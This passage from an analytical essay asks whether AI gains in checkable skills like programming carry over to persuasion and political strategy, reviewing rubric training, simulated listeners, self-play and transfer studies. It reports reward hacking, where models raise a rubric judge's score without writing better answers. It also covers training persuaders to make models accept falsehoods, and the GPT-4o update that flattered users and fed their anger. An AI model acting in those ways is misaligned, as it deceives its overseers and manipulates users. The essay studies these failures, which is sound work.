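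Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters on questions in medicine and science. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten, instead of adding up weights. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, the rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on the judge's marks without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher. The same judge scored both the training and HealthBench, so part of the 31% may come from the model learning what that judge marks highly. The 7% is better evidence of real improvement, because multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

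Rubrics have since spread widely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls them a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rubric-based benchmarks in law, finance, consulting and writing. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, one group found that combining rubric scores for open-ended questions with exact checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone. Premise 3 is therefore wrong if it means reinforcement learning can do nothing without an automatic check.

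The judge can be fooled, however. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge may be biased towards long answers, flattery or answers that include claims about their own quality, and a model can raise its score by exploiting that bias. *Rubric Dropout* tested this by comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's scores for the same model's answers over the course of training. The model learned to get higher scores from the training judge without writing better answers. Hiding a random 30% to 50% of the marking criteria at each step made the scores harder to exploit.

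Calibrating the judge against people has limited benefit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small set of software projects, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

For persuasion, the harder problem is knowing what to put in the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 35.9% on HealthBench when the rubrics drew on reference answers and 32.0% when they didn't. Medicine has experts who know what a good answer contains. But coaching hardly improved the elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, so a rubric written by such debaters might mostly describe arguments that debaters admire. A developer could instead base the rubric on what experiments have found to work, such as giving the listener a lot of information, but the model could then meet that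 criterion by piling up facts, including false ones.

Rubrics suit the parts of political work that experienced people can judge by reading, such as whether a briefing covers the main objections or a speech stays within the party's policy. Training with rubrics can make a model a competent speechwriter without making it more persuasive.

### Training a persuader on a simulated listener

A simulated listener is a model that plays the person being persuaded. It costs almost nothing to run, and a developer can reset it before each attempt.

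Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a persuader this way. They used a theory from economics in which the persuader chooses what evidence to produce but doesn't lie. In the theory's best-known example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without further evidence, the judge would convict no one. The prosecutor therefore picks a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The test incriminates 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all, despite knowing exactly how the test works.

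The training worked as follows.

1. The listener, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, states its position on a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).
2. The persuader, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, argues for the claim.
3. The listener states its position again.
4. The change becomes the score, and reinforcement learning updates the persuader but not the listener.

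Cheng and You trained the persuader on about 2,700 examples from online debates and earlier persuasion research. They then tested it on three listeners, one used in training and two that were not. The table shows the average change in position after three rounds of argument, with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 for comparison.

| Listener | Small persuader before training | Small persuader after GRPO training | DeepSeek-R1 |
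|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.58 | 1.81 |

The gains carried over to the new listeners, so the persuader had learned more than the weaknesses of one model. But the choice of listener made a bigger difference than the training. Even before training, the small persuader moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. When the small persuader had one message instead of three rounds, training raised its effect on Llama only from −0.01 to 0.03 on a seven-point scale.

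Cheng and You also had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and concluded that the listener had changed its position in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This checked whether the listener's behavior looked plausible, but they did not measure whether the trained persuader could change a person's mind.

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade each other of false claims, for example that a writer who worked in Munich had worked in Paris. For each claim, the persuader wrote messages using different psychological strategies, such as appealing to authority, flattering the listener or repeating the claim. The researchers recorded which messages made the listener accept the falsehood, then trained the persuader to favour those messages over the ones that failed. They used 3,000 facts for training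 and 1,919 for testing. In the comparisons involving trained models, the same model played both persuader and listener.

The results were mixed. When the models chose their own strategy, Llama's success rate rose after training from 29.0% to 30.2% and Falcon's from 68.1% to 69.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.4% to 40.8%. After training, Qwen also did worse with seven of the eleven strategies. The largest gain was Llama's when it was told to use flattery, from 20.8% to 33.5%, but flattery had been one of its weakest strategies and the new rate was still well below its best. We also may not learn much about changing a person's view on taxes from a method for making a model accept a falsehood about a writer's workplace.

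### Whether simulated listeners react like people

Direct comparisons suggest that ordinary simulated listeners are poor substitutes. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people explain an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark the replies that changed their minds. Each pair contained one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one reply to the same post that had not. Eight models played the original poster, reading each reply separately and deciding whether it changed the poster's view.

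The models were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, while random guessing would have been wrong half the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The newer model did better, so listeners may improve, but its score was still very low. The task is also hard, because the models had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written. A person might not have done much better, but the study didn't test this.

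A developer only needs the listener to respond to the same things as people do on average, not to predict each individual, but Chen and colleagues found differences there too. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional replies, which made up only 1% of the total, persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24%. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging several of them would not remove the error.

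The simulated listener's errors depended on its instructions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, in 38% of its judgements it accepted an argument that had failed with the real person. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer, this share fell to 9%, but it missed many more of the arguments that had worked.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* found a worse problem for training, which is that mere repetition can sway simulated listeners. The paper tested a persuader written only to repeat, on every turn, that the proposition was true or false. It ranked first out of six persuaders against one kind of ordinary simulated listener and second against another, ahead of most or all of the leading models. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the listener by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments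 moved it by less than one. A persuader trained on these listeners could learn to repeat itself. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, repetition also worked best on Qwen before training.

The same researchers built a better simulated listener. It keeps a list of related beliefs, such as that short videos damage attention and that social media make people stupid, and assigns each a probability. A language model breaks every message into separate claims, and a formula raises or lowers the relevant probabilities. Repetition hardly moved this listener, and the stupid persuader came last. A judge model scored the listener's conversations 81 for human-likeness, about the same as real conversations (80) and higher than those of ordinary simulated listeners (about 64).

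But when the researchers compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar positions, its average error was 0.143, barely better than the ordinary listeners' 0.145. The method also needs a map of related beliefs for every topic, and the researchers had 27 such maps. They warn that a developer who trains on an unfaithful listener may reward the wrong strategies.

These problems help explain why studies with AI listeners disagree about whether larger models persuade better. Cheng and You found that they do. Their Llama listener moved 1.27 points after three rounds with DeepSeek-R1, 0.62 with GPT-4o and 0.23 with a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) compared four Qwen models with between 1.8 and 14 billion parameters and found almost no gain from size. The choice of listener mattered far more, with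 the most persuadable model changing its beliefs about six times as much as the least persuadable one on Roy's measure.

Cheng and You's findings and Roy's disagree less than they seem to. Cheng and You's strongest persuaders differ from the weakest in many ways besides size. When Cheng and You compared two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the average changes were 0.42 and 0.44, which is close to Roy's result. Roy's measure also ignores direction, so a listener who turns against an argument counts the same as one who accepts it. Neither study can settle how a model's size affects its ability to persuade people.

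### Games between models

A model can practise some social skills in games, whose rules provide an exact score. In self-play, copies of the model play against each other, and training makes the winners' choices more likely. The opponents improve along with the player, so the game doesn't become too easy the way a fixed set of programming problems does.

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a game based on Among Us, in which a crew must work out which player is an impostor. They trained models to predict the impostor from the discussion, and rewarded messages that moved other players' beliefs towards the right answer. The models began to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and won about twice as often as models trained only on the usual rewards. This method scores persuasion without a human listener,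 and because the game records who the impostor is, it rewards persuading other players of the truth.

The players are still models, however, so they can settle on habits that work only among themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. With more players, or where players can gain by cooperating, a good move depends on what the others expect. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an AI purely by self-play on a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't exchange messages. Its strategy was incompatible with that of AI players that had learned from human games, and they concluded that self-play alone may not be enough to surpass people at the game. Politics is much more like Diplomacy than like chess. A model that had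 practised building coalitions only with copies of itself might be quite good at it and still misjudge what a human ally would regard as a betrayal.

### What user approval teaches

Companies already have a huge supply of reactions from real people. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a project that started with 180 million promotional tweets and picked out 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets that the same author had posted close together, where one got far more likes than the other. A large model explained the differences, and a small model trained on the explanations became better than models such as GPT-4 at making tweets more persuasive, as measured by likes. That measure is nearly a direct score if the aim is to get likes, but a like from someone who already agreed isn't evidence of whether the tweet changed anyone's mind.

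An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a company trains a model on users' approval. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The changes in the update included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and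 released the update anyway.

The episode is evidence that models can learn social skills from feedback. Pleasing people is a social skill, and the model got better at it quickly enough for the public to notice within days. But a persuader often has to tell people they are wrong, which makes them more likely to press the thumbs-down button. Training on approval would therefore teach a model to avoid the disagreement that persuasion often requires.

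Sycophancy may also make simulated listeners unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy to training on preferences, and suggest it as a reason their models gave in more readily when playing the poster than when observing. If the simulated listener has learned to agree with people, the persuader will get high scores for weak arguments.

### Which parts of politics have a usable score

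The table gives rough judgements about the best score that a developer could use today for different kinds of political work.

| Activity | Best available score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a briefing or speech | A rubric from experienced staff | Whether the audience changes its mind |
| Advertising and fundraising | Clicks and donations | People put off by the message who don't respond |
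| Persuading one person | Measured attitude change, or a reward model trained on it | Whether the change lasts, and whether the claims were true |
| Bargaining over fixed terms | The result of a staged game | Trust, reputation and later dealings |
| Building a coalition | A game between models | How human allies react over months |
| Choosing a campaign's main issue | A simulated electorate | Most of what decides the result |

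Premise 3 is only partly true for single messages and short conversations. Usable scores exist for these, though they are noisier, more expensive or easier to exploit than a program's tests. A company with many users and a large budget could probably train on them. Fundraising is the clearest case, because the donation being measured is the goal itself.

The premise holds up much better for political strategy, because there are too few real campaigns to show where a simulation goes wrong. A developer could run thousands of simulated campaigns, with models playing the voters, journalists and rival parties. But if models mispredict how listeners respond to a single argument, they could be badly wrong about how an electorate responds to months of arguments and counter-arguments.

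## Whether general improvement lifts every skill

Researchers call it transfer when training a model on one set of tasks improves it at tasks outside that set. Premise 4 of the argument holds that gains in programming transfer only partly to persuasion and political strategy. If they transferred fully, a company could make its models better campaigners by training them on code, and it would hardly matter that nobody can score a campaign.

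### Why we might expect broad gains

Pretraining improved many skills that developers weren't targeting. Toby Ord, who wrote the essay on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that for every subject developers had in mind, the training text covered thousands of others, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. The developers of GPT-3 and GPT-4 learned about many of their models' abilities only after the public tried the models.

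Persuasion also depends on abilities that are useful for many other tasks. Someone who wants a councillor to vote for a cycle lane has to know what the lane will cost, work out which objections are serious, and guess what worries that councillor. A model that improves at these should become more persuasive even if its developer never thinks about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of AI's advantage over expert humans to the amount of information it delivered, which fits this account, since models get most of their knowledge from pretraining.

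Benchmark scores provide statistical support. Researchers put models' scores on different benchmarks on the same scale, then find the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the models differ. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and called whatever lies behind it the general factor, or g.

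If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

where k is the number of benchmarks. With 12 unrelated benchmarks, r is 0 and the share is only 8%. With r at 0.5 the share is 54%, and if every benchmark ranked and spaced the models identically it would be 100%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a share of 79.4% for leading models, on what its figures imply were 12 benchmarks. That is what we would see if every pair had a correlation of just under 0.78.

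Other analyses have had similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, gives each model a single number based on about 40 benchmarks in many subjects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found that one number per model predicted benchmark scores well. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that the index rose steadily from 2022 to 2024. It then rose two to three times faster once the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, although other analyses of the data show a smaller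 acceleration. Developers had trained those models with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. If that training had improved only mathematics and code, such a broad index would probably have sped up less.

### Why correlated scores may not mean transfer

Newer models tend to be larger, with more pretraining and more of every kind of post-training, so their scores on different benchmarks would rise together even if training on one skill had never improved another. Similarly, the heights of two cousins in different countries will correlate almost perfectly between the ages of 5 and 15, even though feeding one doesn't make the other grow.

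Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves the cause of the correlations open. There may be an underlying general ability, similar to IQ in people. Or AI companies may work on each subject separately, for example by buying training data for it, and make sure every new model does better on a wide range of them.

Model size probably explains part of the pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis that divided models' abilities into comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the ability most closely related to the other two, and had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. So bigger models seem to be better at many things at once. But premise 4 is about the effect of training a given model on code, and comparisons between big and small models don't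 show that effect.

The choice of benchmarks also limits what the correlations can show. The five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and science, and all of them have answer keys or tests. This fits Wei's remark that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular. A general factor calculated from checkable tasks may or may not extend to persuasion.

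Even among checkable skills, models that are strong at one are sometimes weak at another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on a programming benchmark and on a hard test of general knowledge, though the calculation may have included as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", alongside the general one. Models that score high on it are strong at code but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

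### Training on mathematics and measuring conversation

A better test is to train a model on one kind of task and measure it on another. Yin, Fu and colleagues did this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one copy on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with final answers checked automatically, and another on 5,000 open-ended requests, with responses scored by a reward model built on human preferences. They used the same training method and number of passes through the data for both copies.

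Yin and colleagues then tested both copies on mathematics, programming and open-ended requests. For the open-ended requests, a judge model compared each answer with another model's, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the copy won.

| Test | Before training | After training on mathematics | After training on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
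| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

On AlpacaEval, training on mathematics produced 45% of the gain in conversation that came from training on conversation directly. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71%. The transfer therefore seems partial but substantial.

Training on more checkable questions probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Yin and colleagues compared their models with General-Reasoner, which was trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. The pattern also held for a Qwen model twice the size. A different judge gave every model a lower score but still put the conversation-trained copy well ahead.

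Surprisingly, training on conversation improved programming in the table about as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. If this is true in general, programming benefits from almost any kind of reinforcement learning, while conversation benefits fully only from training on conversation. Programming could then improve faster even if companies put equal effort into both.

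This transfer between skills may not hold for the largest models. Training on just 1,000 open-ended requests produced the entire programming gain, which suggests that it mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Companies that spend vast sums on reinforcement learning are presumably teaching their models some new skills, and those might transfer less.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, found a similar pattern in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Its average score on five tests of open-ended requests and instruction-following rose from 9.6 to 22.6 after training on mathematics alone, and to 30.7 when the training also included open-ended requests. Training on open-ended requests with random scores raised the average only to 11.0, so the gain from mathematics was not just a result of the model getting used to answering.

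Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on four tasks that need little reasoning. Its average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2. About 60% of that gain came from one test, in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. The model had scored only 10% on that test before training, so it may just have learned to answer in the expected form. Its score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

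The training method mattered more than the subject. When Huan and colleagues trained the same model to imitate worked solutions in mathematics, its average on the four tasks fell to 21.1 or 29.0, depending on the style of the solutions. They also examined more than 20 published reasoning models, and again those trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved their other skills more often than those trained by imitation.

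Reinforcement learning on one skill can also make a model worse at others. When Yin and colleagues trained the conversation-trained copy further on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score held up. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved models at puzzles but often made them worse at programming. Training on code helped with most other subjects if the model could already follow instructions, but it could harm a model fresh from pretraining, because that model picked up rigid formatting habits. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), by contrast, training on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%. If transfer is this uneven between skills that a computer can check, we shouldn't assume that training on them reliably improves persuasion.

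According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, training models to follow instructions had generalised to almost everything users asked for, and many people in the industry expected reinforcement learning on mathematics and code to generalise as widely. During 2025, it became apparent that the gains weren't spreading to messier tasks in the same way. This is compatible with the faster rise in Epoch's index, because benchmarks tend to leave out messy tasks.

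### Working out what other people think

Answering open-ended requests well is still very different from persuasion. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want, is more closely related to it. In a typical test question, a woman leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and her brother moves them to a shelf while she is away. The model has to say where she will look for them.

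Reasoning models aren't clearly better at working out what people know. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared them with similar models that lacked the extra training in reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and found that the reasoning models generally did no better. Limiting how long they reasoned improved their scores. They also often seemed to be matching the answer options to the story instead of working out what each person knew.

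*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable. It suggests that RLVR helps models cope when the details of such questions are changed. But it attributes the advantage to greater reliability rather than to any new way of reasoning about people. It also observes that models in general do much better on these tests than they did two years earlier, so the skill has improved a lot, whatever the cause.

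Direct training on theory of mind doesn't necessarily transfer either. According to *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Sarangi and Salam trained small models on theory-of-mind questions with RLVR. The models improved on questions of the same kind, but the improvement disappeared when the structure of the task changed. If direct practice didn't teach these models a general understanding of people, practice at mathematics seems unlikely to.

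If social and mathematical reasoning relied on the same underlying ability, social training should also improve mathematics, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *MARO* (2026) trained models in simulated social settings and found that they got better at mathematics, and that more complex settings helped more. *EIBench* (2026) trained models to handle emotional conversations. Their scores in science, programming and following instructions hardly changed, and their scores on hard mathematics fell slightly.

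None of these experiments measured whether training on mathematics or code made a model better at changing a person's mind. The closest evidence is about pleasing a judge and answering questions about fictional people. It supports premise 4 as worded, but not a version in which programming and persuasion are unrelated.

### Anthropic's single curve and Ord's doubts

Anthropic's in-house institute took the optimistic side in mid-2026. *When AI builds itself* is mainly about AI systems helping to build their successors, but it also claims that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

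The evidence is narrower than the claim, since both examples come from Anthropic's own technical work. On code quality, the essay relies on the opinions of staff, many of whom thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the time of writing. On open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but another copy of Claude judged what counted as success. The essay also mentions explaining jokes and theory of mind, which AI systems failed at for a time and then got good at. Those skills are closer to persuasion, but the essay gives no figures for them.

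Ord had come to a different conclusion in October 2025. He estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token late in pretraining, but at most one bit from every 10,000 tokens or so in reinforcement learning on long problems. He thinks reinforcement learning works anyway because it concentrates this information in a narrow set of skills. As a result, he expects "a lack of breadth and generality" in areas where nobody has trained the model.

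Ord's examples come from the AI company DeepMind, which hoped that a system trained on one Atari video game would learn others more easily. Instead, training on one game usually got in the way of learning the next. DeepMind's Go program could beat any human but couldn't play noughts and crosses. However, these systems weren't pretrained on human text, so they had much less to transfer than a language model does. Ord also stresses that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about whether an attempt succeeded may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a careless internet comment.

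If Ord is right, scores on different benchmarks should become less correlated as companies rely more on reinforcement learning. There is little sign of this yet, since the 79.4% in *One Capability or Many?* comes from August 2026, well into that shift. But companies train heavily for the skills that popular benchmarks measure, so the loss of breadth would appear first in skills those benchmarks mostly leave out, such as persuasion and political strategy.

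In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that an AI that became superintelligent inside a data centre would be like an amazingly bright new graduate who could go into politics, business or journalism. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but "that doesn't necessarily make you super capable". A senior role also takes experience of how a particular organisation works, relationships with people who trust you, and years of watching new situations unfold. Ord guessed that the AI might need anywhere from six months to 20 years to acquire these, depending on the job.

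Even if intelligence transferred perfectly between skills, an AI would still need experience to be good at political strategy. A party leader's knowledge of which colleagues keep their promises, for example, isn't in any training data. Many copies of an AI could gain experience faster than a person by sharing what they learned, but they would still have to wait for events to happen. This need for experience is therefore a stronger objection to unsupported optimism about political strategy than the objection about bits.

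### Judgement about research

Deciding which experiments to run is hard to score but close to programming, so it can be used to test Anthropic's essay and Ord's argument. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the idea from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

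Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean the model has better judgement than the researchers. The rise from one model to the next is more informative, although it depends on a Claude judge.

The essay also compares models with people more directly. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents built on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written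 the scoring rubric. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Choosing the problem may be harder. In the July interview with Wiblin, Ord said it wasn't clear whether AI could work out which mathematical questions were interesting enough to ask. In August, Epoch AI wrote that, as far as it could tell from mathematicians, AI's mathematical insights had so far been of a kind people regularly come up with. Both are informal impressions from mid-2026, when the field was changing quickly.

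By then, models seem to have become very good at designing experiments when somebody else had set the problem, but they were weaker at deciding which problems mattered. This fits Anthropic's own description of large gaps that persist when Claude has to choose the goals. A campaign manager has to do both. Picking the next message to test resembles the work Anthropic gave its agents, while realising that an election could be about housing instead of crime is more like choosing the problem.

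Research judgement is also easier to score than political judgement. An AI company can rerun an experiment with one thing changed and measure the result within hours or days. Fast progress in choosing experiments therefore shows that a skill can improve quickly when checking takes hours or days, but not that it will improve quickly when there is no usable check.

### What companies choose to train

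Programming is easy to check, and it is also what AI companies most want their models to do. Daniel Paleka, in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), argues that this priority explains much of the gap. In his view, every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research and has little reason to work on anything else, except to raise or earn money. The industry is too small to have many priorities.

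According to Paleka, broad pretraining made models better at tasks of all kinds between 2019 and 2023 without anyone intending it. Since then, progress has again depended on the data and training environments that companies choose. Paleka therefore expects that for a year or two, public models will be much worse than they could be at tasks unrelated to AI research. In this forecast, companies will turn to other tasks once AI research is automated, and teachers and novelists will see AI improve at their work more abruptly than researchers did.

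Karpathy's view has moved in this direction. In 2025 he emphasised whether a task can be checked. In a 2026 interview, summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he added that users are at the mercy of whatever the companies "happen to put into the mix". His example is the sudden improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to a choice about training data. Models do very well in areas that were part of their reinforcement learning and struggle outside them. A model can reorganise a program of 100,000 lines and still advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

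The two explanations are hard to separate because companies choose which skills to train partly by how easy the results are to check. Wiblin gives three reasons why companies have put so much work into coding: it responds well to training because feedback is plentiful, the market is large because programmers are expensive, and better coding speeds up AI research. Only the first reason concerns verifiability. Still, the two explanations lead to different predictions, and general improvement leads to a third set.

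| If the gap depends mainly on... | A skill that no company trains | Two skills that companies value equally, one easy to check and one hard | A company starts serious training on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Rises with the others | Rise together | Little extra gain |
| Verifiability | Rises only if it resembles checkable tasks | The easily checked skill moves ahead | Slow and expensive gains |
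| Company priorities | Falls behind | Rise together | A sudden jump |

Models have improved at Epoch AI's benchmark of puzzles from a game that it keeps secret, although companies are unlikely to have trained on that game. Models also program nearly as well in obscure languages as in common ones. Company priorities alone can't easily explain these results. But both tasks are checkable and resemble tasks that companies do train on, so the results are compatible with both general improvement and verifiability as explanations. Epoch AI considers it an open question how far such gains extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

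If Paleka is right about AI companies' priorities, research judgement is the best available example of a skill they value at least as much as programming. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's new code but still trails people at choosing what to work on. We would expect this gap if AI improves faster at skills whose results are easier to check. Yet the rapid gains in choosing experiments suggest that a determined company can make progress on a skill that is fairly hard to score.

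The effect of serious training is easiest to see in conversation. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, direct training raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 61.2, and the score rose with each increase in the number of requests, from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,000. OpenAI's accidental training of GPT-4o in flattery also worked within a single update. Both cases look more like a sudden jump than slow and expensive gains, but in both the developer could train on a score that was easy to obtain. A jump in persuasion would also be weaker evidence for Paleka's view than it might seem, because a skill that has improved steadily for years will seem to arrive all at once if people notice only whether a model's speeches are good enough to use.

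Karpathy's combined view implies that AI improves quickly at a skill when the results can be checked and someone trains it on that skill. By Dubach's account, Karpathy thinks a small company could provide that training in a field the big ones have neglected. Fundraising would be an obvious candidate. Political strategy would first need both a usable way to check results and a company that cares about it.

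## How to compare progress in different skills

To say that AI improves faster at programming than at persuasion, we have to compare tests passed with points of attitude change, and these have no common unit. Is a rise from 60% to 75% of tests passed bigger or smaller than a rise from 4 to 8 points of persuasive effect? The answer depends on the yardstick, and there are at least four to choose from:

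1. Change in raw score. How many points has the model gained on the skill's own test?
2. Doubling time of task length. If we rate tasks by how long they take people, how many months pass before models can handle tasks twice as long?
3. Position relative to humans. What share of people does the model beat?
4. Results in the world. When someone uses the model for a real purpose, do clients accept the work, or do votes change?

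### One invented year, several answers

The figures in this table are invented. They compare last year's model with this year's. For persuasion, "task length" means how long an average person would have to talk to a listener to have the same effect as the model.

| Yardstick | Programming | Persuasion | Which improved faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, in points | 60 → 75 | 4 → 8 | Programming |
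| Raw score, as a ratio | × 1.25 | × 2 | Persuasion |
| Task length | 1 hour → 4 hours | 5 minutes → 10 minutes | Programming, which doubled every 6 months instead of every 12 |
| Share of human practitioners beaten | 40% → 60% | 30% → 97% | Persuasion |
| Results in the world | 10 → 20 of every 100 paid jobs accepted | 2 → 2 votes changed per 1,000 people reached | Programming |

Persuasion moves ahead of programming in the fourth row because, under the example's assumptions, nearly all human persuaders score between 3 and 8 points, while programmers differ much more. It falls behind in the last row because the extra effect is assumed to fade before polling day.

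### What a point is worth

To compare the sizes of two improvements, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has such a scale. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

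Games are a partial exception, because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at chess. The Elo system rates players so that a lead of a given size always means the same odds of winning. We could rate persuaders this way too, by giving two of them similar listeners and seeing who changes their listeners' opinions more. But the ratings would depend on how noisy the contest was. The persuader with a 5-point advantage in the earlier example won 57% of the time with one listener each and 96% with 100. That is a lead of about 50 Elo points in the first contest and 550 in the second, though both persuaders were just as skilled in one as in the other. Lewis notes something similar in sport, where the stronger tennis player wins more reliably than the stronger football team.

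Ranking AI against humans avoids much of the problem of choosing a scale, because it only requires knowing who performs better. If a model persuades listeners more than any person can, that stays true however we stretch the scale. But a model's rank also depends on how much people differ from one another, which has nothing to do with how fast AI is improving.

The right measure therefore depends on the claim. A doubling time or the gain on a fixed test best suits the argument about feedback, because that argument is about speed. A comparison with human performance suits Altman's forecast.

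### METR's task-length measure

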